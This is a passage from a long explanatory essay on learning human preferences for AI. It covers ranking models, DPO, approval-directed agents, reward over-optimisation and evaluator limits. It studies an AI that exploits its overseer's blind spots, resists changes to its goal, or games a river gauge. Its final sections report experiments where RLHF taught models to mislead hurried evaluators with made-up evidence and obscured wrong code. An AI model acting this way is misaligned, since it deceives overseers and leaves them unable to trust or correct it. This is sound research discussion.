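For example, suppose the council member ranks the levee, the warning system and the channel, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0. She ranks the levee above the warning system 73% of the time. An adviser that compares only options next to each other in a ranking ignores this pair whenever the channel is between them. The levee is on top in 86% of those rankings. In the remaining rankings it beats the warning system only 70% of the time, so the adviser underestimates how much she prefers it.

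The theoretical advantage of whole rankings has been hard to detect in practice. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) compared the two methods on three tasks for a simulated robot arm. The rankings came from GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that can read images, not from people. It ranked still pictures of the robot by how close the robot seemed to finishing the task. The team then trained one reward model on whole rankings and another on the pairs within such rankings. The table gives the share of final test episodes in which the robot succeeded, averaged over five training runs.

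| Pictures per ranking | Open drawer: whole | Open drawer: pairs | Close door: whole | Close door: pairs | Press button: whole | Press button: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 83% | 40% | 44% | 22% | 36% |
| 4 | 86% | 84% | 48% | 52% | 41% | 45% |
| 5 | 81% | 89% | 54% | 47% | 26% | 7% |

Splitting rankings into pairs did better than using whole rankings in six of the nine comparisons. The largest gap favoured whole rankings, on the button task with five pictures, but it was not statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons. Katkuri and colleagues take this as a hint that whole rankings help with longer lists. With only five runs and such uneven results, it is safer to conclude that the experiment could not show which method is better.

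The same study also asked the image model to compare two pictures at a time, with the same number of queries. The robot succeeded 89%, 39% and 38% of the time on the three tasks, about as often as with rankings. A ranking of five pictures contains more information than one comparison, but the image model may have made more mistakes with longer lists. People might make different mistakes, so the result is weak evidence about which format suits a human evaluator.

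### What the rankings cannot fix

More rankings would make the estimates more precise, but some features of the utilities would remain arbitrary. The most obvious is the zero point. Only differences between utilities affect the predictions, so the designer has to fix the zero point by convention. Noothigattu and colleagues set one option's utility to 0, while Zhu and colleagues require the weights in their model to add up to 0. Under either convention, a negative score for the buyouts does not mean that the council member would rather do nothing. To find out, the adviser would have to include "do nothing" among the candidates.

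The zero point can also differ between groups of options. Suppose she ranks flood measures in some queries and designs for a new library in others, but never ranks a flood measure against a library design. If the adviser gives each option its own utility, it can add ten to the utility of every library design without changing its predictions for these queries. A neural reward model would still produce scores for both groups, but any comparison between them would depend on how the network happened to generalise. The same problem arises in comparing answers to different prompts when evaluators only rank answers to the same prompt.

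The scale is arbitrary too, because it depends on the assumed amount of noise. Utilities of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give the same probabilities as utilities of 20, 10, 0 and −10 with ten times as much noise. The usual formula sets the noise to a standard size, so a gap of 1 means only that the evaluator ranks the better option higher 73% of the time.

This matters when the adviser compares two people. One council member might care deeply about the levee but rank the measures hastily at the end of a long meeting, while another might have only a mild preference but check every answer twice. The reward model could assign a larger gap to the second member because her answers are more consistent, and the scale measures only consistency.

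### Why similar options cause trouble

The Plackett-Luce model also makes the strong assumption that adding options to a list doesn't change how often one existing option is picked relative to another. If the council member's utility for the levee is 1 higher than for the warning system, she picks the levee 2.72 times as often as the warning system, whatever else the adviser offers. This property is called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

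The model fails when two options are nearly the same. Suppose half of a town's residents prefer a levee and half prefer buyouts, so the model gives both the same utility. The adviser then adds an identical levee built by a different firm, and residents don't care which firm builds it. The model now predicts that each of the three options will get a third of the first choices, so two-thirds of the town will pick a levee. But the residents who wanted a levee would split between the two firms, and half the town would still pick buyouts. The economist Gérard Debreu made this objection in 1960, and textbooks usually illustrate it with red and blue buses.

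The model goes wrong because it treats the noise in each option as independent. In the town, a resident who likes one levee more than average also likes the other more than average, so the two levees' utilities are correlated across residents. An adviser could use a model that includes these correlations, and the obvious choice is the *correlated probit*, in which the residents' utilities follow a joint normal distribution with an average for each option and a correlation for each pair.

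*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that no amount of pairwise data can reveal these correlations. For example, suppose two towns are each choosing between a levee, a floodwall and a wetland, and all three options have the same average utility. In Eastbank, anyone who likes the levee also likes the floodwall, while opinions about the wetland are unrelated to either. In Westbank, opinions about all three are unrelated. Every pairwise vote in both towns splits 50–50, so the adviser cannot tell the towns apart.

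If the adviser asks for a favourite among all three, each option gets a third of the votes in Westbank, but in Eastbank the wetland gets about half and the levee and floodwall share the rest.

Pairs are also insufficient when the options' averages differ. The share of people who prefer one option to another depends on the average gap between the two options divided by how much that gap varies from person to person. A small average gap that varies little can therefore produce the same vote as a large one that varies widely. For three options, the pairwise votes provide three percentages, but the model has four unknowns even after the designer fixes its zero and scale.

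Three-way data supplies the missing information. People can rank three options in six orders, and the shares who choose each order provide five independent percentages. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these percentages determine the averages and correlations exactly. The adviser can calculate these percentages without full rankings by combining people's favourites among three options with pairwise votes. For example, the share of people who rank levee, floodwall, wetland in that order equals the share who prefer the floodwall to the wetland, minus the share who like the floodwall best of the three.

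For a longer list of options, the team's method solves many groups of three and joins them through the pairs they share. The data it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of options, which is close to the theoretical minimum. But the guarantee becomes much weaker if people hardly ever give some of the possible orders.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the method on people's rankings of sushi and their ratings of jokes and films. The models were given a person's ordering of four items and predicted which of two others that person would prefer. On a sushi dataset in which everyone had ranked every item, the correlated model was right 68% of the time when trained on groups of three and 65% when trained on pairs. On one version of the Netflix film data, the figures were 61% and 56%.

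The improvement over the ordinary model with no correlations was much smaller. That model scored 66% on the same sushi data and matched the correlated model on most of the other datasets. The researchers explain that some items are more popular than others, so a model can predict fairly well without information about an individual's tastes. On artificial data with equal averages and strong correlations, the correlated model reached 79% and the ordinary one was no better than guessing.

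Correlations made a clearer difference when the researchers used the models to choose a menu of two kinds of sushi. The ordinary model picked two kinds of tuna because both were popular, while the correlated model picked tuna and sea urchin. People disagree sharply about sea urchin, but those who love it tend to be less keen on tuna. The menu with both gave more people in the test group one of their favourites. An adviser that prepares a shortlist for a whole town could make the same mistake and offer two levees.

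In MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences*, Emma Frejinger, a computer scientist who did not take part in the work, calls it a crucial breakthrough. The proof establishes what cannot be learned from comparing pairs. It is less certain that collecting groups of three is worth the effort for language models, because the real datasets contained only food, jokes and films, and the gains over the ordinary model were modest.

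### One utility for many people

Developers often fit a single reward model to the combined answers of many evaluators. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that this goes beyond the original idea of the model, in which one person has fixed utilities and sometimes misjudges them. The fit treats disagreement between people as noise, so a town split evenly between levees and buyouts looks the same as a town where nobody prefers either.

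The combined fit can also contradict a majority's preference. Suppose 51 residents rank the levee first, the warning system second and the buyouts last, while another 49 rank the warning system first, the buyouts second and the levee last. The levee beats each alternative by 51 votes to 49, and the warning system beats the buyouts by 100 to 0.

If the adviser fits the Bradley-Terry rule to all these pairs, the best-fitting utilities are 0.71 for the warning system, 0 for the levee and −0.80 for the buyouts. The reward model would predict that 67% of residents prefer the warning system to the levee, but only 49% do. Fitting the whole rankings instead raises the prediction to 72%. More data of the same kind would not help, because the error comes from using one set of utilities for two groups with different preferences.

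This happens because the maximum likelihood fit has to match each option's total number of wins, which is 149 for the warning system, 102 for the levee and 49 for the buyouts. When every pair is compared the same number of times, the fitted utilities follow the order of these totals. In effect, the adviser ranks the options by the Borda count, a points-based voting system, even if its designer never meant to choose a voting rule.

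This result is not necessarily bad for the town, since nobody ranks the warning system last and 49 residents rank the levee last. Noothigattu and colleagues do not consider such cases pathological, and they prove that the fit has other sensible properties. For example, an extra vote for the levee over the warning system can never lower the levee's position. But if two neighbourhoods each produce a reward model that puts the levee above the warning system, a model fitted to their combined answers can reverse that order.

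None of this accounts for how much is at stake for each person. The 49 residents who rank the levee last would give the same rankings whether they stood to lose their farms to it or just disliked the view.

A designer can avoid some of these problems by fitting a separate model to each person and combining the results with a voting rule chosen in advance. Researchers working with a food-rescue charity did this to decide which organisations should receive donations. They used the Borda count, which would still select the warning system in the example above, but the town could choose a different rule. However, each person has to answer enough queries to fit a separate model. A study of kidney exchange instead pooled online workers' judgments about which patients should have priority.

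### Do trained models reproduce the rankings?

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested whether openly available language models trained on people's preferences rank answers as people do. They used pairs of answers that people or other evaluators had already compared, and measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer. Most of the models got fewer than 60% of the pairs right, where guessing would give 50%.

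On one dataset, four models, including Llama 2 Chat and Gemma, scored 40% to 42% without an adjustment for length and 53% or 54% with it. People often prefer the longer answer, but a longer answer usually has a lower probability because each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below 1.

These figures describe the policy, which writes the answers, and not a reward model. A reward model can rank answers well even if the policy trained on it does not. Some of the tested policies never had a separate reward model at all. Their developers used *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which trains the policy on the pairs themselves. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry rule, but it replaces the utility of an answer with:

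β × log(new probability of the answer / its probability under the reference model)

The reference model is a copy of the policy from before this training, and β controls how closely the new policy must stay to it. DPO therefore rewards the policy for increasing the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's, but the preferred answer may still be the less likely of the two.

Chen and colleagues derive what perfect training would achieve:

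new odds = old odds × (a / (1 − a))^(1/β)

Here the odds are the probability of the preferred answer divided by that of the rejected one, and a is the share of people who prefer the preferred answer. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected answer 100 times as likely as the preferred one, and a = 0.75. With β = 0.5, the odds rise from 0.01 to only 0.09, so the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. With β = 0.1, they rise to about 590. Keeping the policy close to its reference model therefore causes some wrong rankings.

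That accounts for only part of the shortfall. Perfect training would have given the four models a typical accuracy between 73% and 99%, depending on the model and the adjustment for length. In one training run with a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, DPO corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs before it began to overfit. It mostly widened the gap on pairs the model had already ranked correctly, so the training error can keep falling while the number of correct rankings barely changes.

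People use these models to write answers, and a model that writes good answers may still rank two existing ones badly. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They compared it with the *win rate*, which is how often a judge prefers the model's answers to another model's. The two rose together early in training, but later the ranking accuracy kept improving while the win rate fell. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) goes further and argues that win rate is the only relevant measure unless one makes extra assumptions.

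The models that scored below 60% date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may do better. But the weakness in DPO remains a concern. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) lists difficulty correcting wrong rankings among the method's known limitations. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO can also reverse a correct order. In a small artificial example with three actions, one pair had 50 comparisons and the other two had only 5 each. DPO put the actions in the wrong order and left the policy with a lower average reward than before training. With 10 comparisons for each pair, it improved the policy. Active query selection could cause the same problem, because it may collect far more comparisons for some pairs than for others.

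## Using the learned preferences to choose actions

With a fitted reward model, the adviser can search for the measure with the highest score, or its developers can use RLHF to train a policy that writes high-scoring proposals directly. Searching takes computation at every decision, while training takes a lot of computation at the start and little afterwards, which suits a chatbot that answers millions of questions. Both methods select whatever the reward model scores highly, so errors in the scores affect both.

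### Acting on predicted approval

Paul Christiano, who was first author on the 2017 experiments with simulated robots and Atari games, gave the fullest account of the searching method in a 2014 essay. The essay appears on Arbital, a website of technical explanations, as *Approval directed agents*. His agent takes the action it predicts its overseer would rate highest after long thought.

Most of these ratings are hypothetical. The adviser predicts what the council member would say if she spent a few hours on each proposal, so she doesn't have to read them all and can direct many such agents at once. The prediction can also assume advantages that she will never have, such as a staff of assistants or hindsight. Christiano prefers to imagine hours of thought rather than years, because very long reflection might change the overseer's priorities in surprising ways.

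An agent that understands ordinary language could make the prediction by answering a question about how the overseer would rate the action, from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Language models can now attempt such questions, although their accuracy is limited by how well they understand the overseer. Christiano was less comfortable with an agent that learns approval only from labelled examples, as a reward model fitted to rankings does. He thought this might be fine with caution, but he would not have wanted to use it where the stakes were high.

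He argues for the design by contrasting it with agents that pursue a fixed goal. Suppose the developers forget about the farms downstream and tell the adviser only to minimise damage to buildings. A goal-directed adviser would keep sending water onto the farms. If it were capable enough, it might also resist a change of goal, because the new goal would lead to more damaged buildings. An approval-directed adviser estimates what the council member would think of each measure, including any that changes its own design. Its developers don't have to decide in advance how much farms matter.

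Christiano also expects mistakes to do less harm. If an apathetic overseer rates proposals superficially, the agent will work half-heartedly, which someone will probably notice, rather than pursue a distorted version of his values with full effort. A companion essay, Arbital's *Act based agents*, adds that an agent needs only the vaguest understanding of people to know that they would object to being killed. Even with a somewhat inaccurate model of their preferences, the agent would ask them what to do and not manipulate them, which gives them a chance to correct the model's remaining errors.

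In this design, the less able of the agent and the overseer also limits the quality of the decisions, because an action has to look good to both. An approval-directed chess program plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best moves. If the adviser can see that an upstream wetland would work better than a levee, but the council member would not agree even after hours of study, the adviser will recommend the levee.

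Christiano's answer is to improve the overseer along with the agent. The agent can advise the overseer on how to judge, and it can later oversee a more powerful successor. The overseer can also rate smaller steps, such as how a chess program explores possible moves, instead of its final choice. If the agent can predict the overseer's careful judgment of each of billions of such steps, the whole system may become much smarter than the overseer. According to Arbital, this requires people to stay close enough in ability to their agents that a person can evaluate in a few days a decision the AI makes in a few seconds.

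Christiano was cautiously optimistic that this would make approval-directed agents about as useful as goal-directed ones. He thought the more important question was probably whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed parts.

### Does the search find the overseer's mistakes?

In *Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice collects doubts about whether the design really differs from pursuing a goal, since the agent still takes the action that maximises a score. A defender can answer that the overseer would disapprove of relentless maximising, but then somebody has to specify what the agent does instead.

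This doubt matters more when the agent considers many plans. Suppose the overseer would greatly overrate one plan in a million, even after careful thought. An agent that considers three plans will almost never come across such a plan, but an agent that considers ten million will almost certainly find one and choose it. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the agent selects for high ratings, and a mistake in a plan's favour raises its rating just as real merit does.

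Some critics conclude that the adviser should care about whether houses stay dry, not about ratings. It would then treat a flaw in its own judgment as a danger and try to avoid plans that exploit it, whereas an adviser that only wanted high ratings would have no reason to do so.

Defenders reply that the developers would have to train this concern into the adviser using the same fallible human judgments. Suppose a plan only makes the river gauge read low, and an evaluator rewards it because she thinks the river has dropped. The adviser may then learn to aim for low gauge readings. Considering only a few plans isn't automatically safe either, because some process selected them. The overseer needs to judge correctly only the plans the agent can find, not every conceivable plan. This is easier if the overseer can inspect the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan.

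Christiano's reply is to apply approval to the agent's reasoning too. If the agent took each step of reasoning only because the overseer would approve of it, it would not look for his blind spots, since he would disapprove of the search. But the overseer could also misjudge a step of reasoning, so this approach helps only if he judges small steps more reliably than whole plans. That seems plausible for arithmetic, but less so for an argument about the town's next fifty years.

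The objection is convincing against an agent that searches an enormous number of plans using a fixed, imperfect model of its overseer. It does not show that approval is a worse guide than a trained-in goal, which can also be slightly wrong and cause a powerful search to choose bad plans.

Approval-direction does better against deliberate deception, provided that the agent uses the overseer's present judgment. An adviser that chose actions to get the highest eventual rating would have a reason to mislead the council member about the levee's price. If it instead chose plans by how she would rate them before they were carried out, it would drop the plan "mislead the council member about the price" because she would rate it very low.

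People sometimes behave this way. A man who takes pride in his honesty wants a friend he admires to call him honest, but he won't trick the friend into saying so, because when he considers the trick, he imagines the friend disapproving of it. The comparison suggests that a capable mind can have this kind of motivation, but not that developers know how to produce it in a machine.

One can therefore accept the idea behind approval-directed agents but reject the training methods that Christiano proposed for them later in the 2010s, in which people and AI assistants build a stronger overseer over many rounds. This position still leaves two problems. The overseer inside the agent is a learned substitute that may come to differ from the real person, and even an accurate substitute cannot judge a plan that depends on ideas the person has never encountered.

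### What an order leaves out

An agent can predict its overseer's rankings perfectly and still choose badly, because a ranking doesn't show how much is at stake. Christiano illustrates this with an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge. The agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and believes the overseer knows for certain whether it will.

To put numbers on the example, suppose that a safe crossing is worth 1, a collapse costs 1,000 and taking a detour is worth 0. The expected value of crossing is:

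0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01

The agent should take the detour. But an overseer who knows that the bridge is sound will rank crossing first, so the agent expects crossing to come first 99% of the time. If it takes the action most likely to be ranked first, it will drive across.

A fitted reward model can make the same mistake. Suppose the overseer ranks crossing and detouring for thousands of such bridges, knowing each time whether the bridge will hold. Crossing comes first in 99% of the rankings, so the Bradley-Terry rule gives it a utility log(99), or about 4.6, higher than detouring. Every ranking has the same weight in this calculation, including the rare ones where crossing would be disastrous.

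Christiano suggests two fixes and thinks the overseer should probably use both. One is to judge the action by what the agent knew at the time, approving of crossing only if the agent had established that the bridge was safe. The overseer would then put the detour first in every case, and an ordinary ranking would be enough. But this requires the overseer to know what the agent believed.

The other fix is for the overseer to give ratings that reflect the stakes. On a scale where a collapse scores 0 and a safe crossing scores 1, the detour should score about 0.999. Crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent takes the detour. But the overseer must then place very unequal outcomes on one scale, which may be hard, given how much less consistent the lawyers and art experts were when they scored than when they compared.

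A designer could get some of the same information from rankings by making risk part of the candidate actions. The overseer would compare the detour with a bridge that has a 1 in 500 chance of collapsing, then with one that has a 1 in 2,000 chance. With the values above, he should refuse the first bridge, accept the second, and be indifferent at 1 in 1,001. The probability at which he switches shows how bad a collapse is relative to the time saved. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives utilities from choices between gambles in much the same way. However, people may struggle to weigh such small chances, and the designer has to know which risks to ask about.

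Christiano adds that the agent should sometimes consult the real overseer on high-stakes decisions, even when it has predicted his answer correctly, so that it will also ask when it is wrongly confident.

### Why the top score is usually too high

Choosthe candidate with the highest score tends to select one whose score is too high, even when the stakes are ordinary and the reward model is right on average. Suppose all the adviser's candidates are equally good, and each predicted score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The adviser will pick the candidate with the most positive error, and the score will overstate that candidate's utility by about 1.0 on average among 4 candidates, 2.5 among 100 and 3.9 among 10,000.

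In this case the adviser loses nothing, because every candidate is equally good. If candidates really differ, a high score reflects both merit and luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the division, which in the simplest case, with normal distributions and errors that average zero, is:

expected true utility = average + (score − average) × V / (V + E)

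V is the variance of the true utilities and E is the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, half of the apparent advantage is real. The best-looking of 100 candidates would score about 3.5 above the average but be only about 1.8 better. That still beats the best-looking of 4, which would be about 0.7 better than average. Under this formula, considering more candidates always helps a little.

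*Over-optimisation* is worse, because the true utility falls while the score keeps rising. It requires errors to be concentrated among the highest-scoring actions. Gao and colleagues give the example of training data in which longer answers were always better. The reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a search for high scores will then select answers longer than those for which this was true.

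The adviser could have a similar weakness. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 has features that cause the reward model to score it 10 when its true utility is −10. The other proposals follow the formula above, with an average of 0 and both variances equal to 1.

| Candidates searched | Chance of including a misleading one | Average top score | Average true utility of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.5 | 0.7 |
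| 30 | 3% | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.0 | −5.5 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10.0 | −10.0 |

The top score rises with each row of the table, but the true utility peaks at around 30 candidates. The adviser cannot detect this peak from the scores.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this effect carefully in language models. Having people judge enough answers would have been very expensive, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then selected answers that the smaller models scored highly and checked how the gold model scored them.

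The gold score first rose and then fell, both when the team trained a policy by reinforcement learning and when they used *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

To compare different amounts of optimisation, the team used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, which measures how far a policy's choices have moved from those of the policy it started as. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. That gives 0.6 for 4 answers, 3.6 for 100 and 10.0 for 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL, the gold score followed these curves:

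best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α measures the early benefit of optimisation and β measures how quickly the harm builds up. In the best-of-n formula, the score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the benefit is gone at twice that distance. The team derived this formula from searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for searches of up to 60,000.

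Larger reward models and more data both raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. A larger policy didn't over-optimise more than a smaller one, although the team tried only two sizes.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge an important gap in the experiment. The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the curves show only the harm from errors in the smaller reward models. People also make mistakes about what they want, which would add to the harm. The gold model may also have shared some weaknesses with the models trained on its labels, in which case its scores would not have revealed them.

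Over-optimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods. It measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4, and Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

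How far can the adviser safely search with the rankings it has? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit. They assume that the true utilities of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a policy trained on M comparisons that has moved a KL distance of at most K, the average improvement is no more than:

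σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The term p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to any one prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in the minimum sets the limit. If K is smaller, a wider search could help. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more searching cannot raise the limit, and it risks over-optimisation. For best-of-n, where K grows like log n, the useful number of candidates therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons.

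More data also improves results very slowly. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of people, and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best improvement each smaller model could achieve grew roughly linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Over this 500-fold range, √(log M) rises by only about 40%.

The fit was close, and it remained good when the team added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, though, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. The theory also assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, whereas a real reward model generalises. The team used the gold model to find each peak, which a developer who can rely only on the judgments of busy people cannot do. The formula is more useful for showing how the limit grows than for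 deciding when the town's adviser should stop.

### Holding the search back

The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from familiar behaviour. During training, the developers subtract a multiple λ of the KL from the policy's reward. The best policy under this rule has a simple form:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(score / λ)

The misleading proposals make up one in 1,000 of the adviser's original proposals and score 10. If all the others score 0, the trained adviser makes a misleading proposal 96% of the time with λ = 1, 13% with λ = 2, and about 1% with λ = 4. But the penalty holds back good unusual proposals in the same way. If the adviser has rarely suggested wetlands, a strong penalty will keep wetlands rare even when the council member loves them.

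The evidence for the penalty is mixed. Aouad and colleagues call limiting divergence the consensus remedy for over-optimisation. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did no better than stopping training early. At any given distance from the original policy, the gold score was the same with or without it. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. They also note that KL is an imperfect measure of risk, since a small, well-targeted change can greatly alter what a policy does.

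*Pessimistic scores* are more selective because the adviser subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each score, so an action has to be both promising and well tested to score well. Suppose the adviser predicts a utility of 1.0 for the levee, with a standard error of 0.2 from a hundred comparisons. It predicts 1.5 for a floating barrier, with a standard error of 1.3 from only four comparisons. The barrier has the higher predicted utility, but if the adviser subtracts one standard error from each prediction, the levee scores 0.8 and the barrier scores 0.2.

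Zhu and colleagues prove that, when the utility is a weighted sum of known features, there are cases in which an agent that maximises the ordinary fitted score falls short of the best action by at least 0.1 on average, however many rankings it has. The pessimistic agent's shortfall shrinks towards zero as rankings accumulate. The proof requires the rankings to cover the good actions well enough, because a pessimistic agent cannot recommend a measure that nobody has compared with anything.

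The adviser also has to estimate its own uncertainty. One way is to train several reward models and distrust the actions on which they disagree. This fails if the models all make the same mistake, such as learning that longer answers are better, because they will then agree. Aouad and colleagues report that combining models in this way and making other pessimistic adjustments can reduce over-optimisation, but according to the title of one work they cite, these methods "mitigate but do not eliminate" it.

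*Fresh rankings* address the cause more directly. If the adviser starts producing misleading plans, the council member can rank them last, and the next reward model will learn to score such plans low. The policy that played endless rallies in Pong was not corrected in this way.

The formula for reinforcement learning gives a rough idea of the benefit. If the developers divide a total distance d into k rounds with new rankings in each, every round covers d/k and contributes (d/k) × (α − β × log(d/k)). Adding the rounds together gives:

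d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

Fresh rankings therefore add β × d × log k to the final score. Four rounds add 1.4 × β × d and sixteen rounds add 2.8 × β × d, so doubling the benefit of four rounds takes four times as many. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it must fail when the rounds become very short. The rounds leave α unchanged, so they don't remove the ordinary shortfall that comes from selecting actions whose predicted scores are too high by chance.

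New rankings cannot correct the evaluator's mistakes. If she overrates a plan because she has no time to read it properly or wrongly predicts its effects, she will rank it highly in every round.

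## When judging the actions takes more thought than people can give

The adviser may ask an evaluator for more judgments than she has time to make, or for a single judgment that takes more thought than she can manage. A town can solve much of the first problem by hiring more evaluators, but this helps little when a judgment is too hard for any of them.

### Counting the work

Suppose the adviser shows the council member 20 flood measures, two at a time, and wants a complete ranking. There are 20! possible orders, about 2.4 billion billion, and in the worst case each answer rules out no more than half of those that remain. She therefore needs at least 62 comparisons, since log2(20!) ≈ 61.1. At two minutes each, roughly the pace of the lawyers who compared legal documents, the ranking takes about two hours.

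| Measures to rank | Fewest comparisons in the worst case | Time at two minutes each | Time to compare every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 20 | 62 | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| 100 | 525 | 17.5 hours | 165 hours |

The adviser rarely needs a complete ranking, though. It can ask about the most informative pairs, divide those queries among several council members, and use the reward model to predict the rest.

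Suppose one of the measures is a drainage plan with ten steps, and each step could turn out in five ways. The plan could then take 5^10 = 9,765,625 courses. At one second per course, the council member would need 113 days of nonstop thinking to consider them all, and an eleventh step would raise that to a year and a half. Dividing the comparisons among several people doesn't help, because anyone who compares this plan with another still has to consider the same 9.8 million courses.

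An experienced drainage engineer can often judge a plan by looking at the few steps most likely to go wrong, without listing every possible course of events. A council member who doesn't know which steps those are will probably go by what she can see, such as the plan's length or how confidently it is worded.

### Why shortcuts do more damage than slips

Random slips average out as answers accumulate, but errors caused by shortcuts, like those caused by mistaken beliefs, do not. Suppose the council member picks the longer of two plans 70% of the time, and the longer plan is worse. If the adviser collects 101 such answers about the same pair, the worse plan will almost certainly have a majority, and further answers will make the reward model more confident that it is the better one.

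The fitted weights show how a shortcut turns into a preference. Suppose her choices follow the Bradley-Terry rule with:

uA − uB = 1 × (quality of A − quality of B) + 0.5 × (pages in A − pages in B)

She doesn't care about page count itself and only uses it as a sign of thoroughness. With enough varied comparisons, the adviser will recover both weights, because a weight of 0.5 per page accurately describes how she chooses. Her rankings don't show whether she enjoys long reports or merely trusts them. The reward model will score two extra pages as highly as one unit of quality, and since pages are much easier to produce, training on this score is likely to lead to over-optimisation.

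Even careless answers may lean in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite sixty years of behavioural research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or make up a preference from cues in the question. They removed the annotators who answered most inconsistently from two RLHF datasets. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If these annotators had only added random noise around the same average as everyone else, removing them should have changed much less. But the flips don't show which verdicts were right, since the inconsistent annotators may also have had different values.

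### What a policy learns from hurried approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when a policy trains on the kind of approval hurried people give. They used two tasks with known correct answers so they could compare approval with correctness.

In the question-answering task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The team hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge whether a program solved a problem, and could write and run tests.

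The team trained the question-answering model once with a reward model that imitated earlier human judgments of similar arguments, and once with a reward model that imitated people's votes between chatbot answers in Chatbot Arena. The programming task had too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. They chose this rule because the students in a pilot wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

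The evaluators then judged outputs for 250 questions in each task, without knowing whether the model had written them before or after RLHF.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

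The models barely became more accurate in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues found that the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accept, rose by 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points on the two tasks, a relative increase of about 60% on each. They calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise.

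The evaluators made at least as much effort the second time. They used the full three minutes on the passages both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. Wrong outputs from models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

The question-answering model made up evidence even before RLHF, but some of it was nonsensical, and the model's arguments sometimes started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The pre-RLHF model's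 program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

### Did the experiment leave honesty a chance?

In *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and found that the question-answering model could rarely have worked out the right answer during training. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-4o classified at least 86% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded right.

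Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both models. They also switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they removed the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy was around chance and didn't decline as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on the choice of model or prompt as well as on the missing text.

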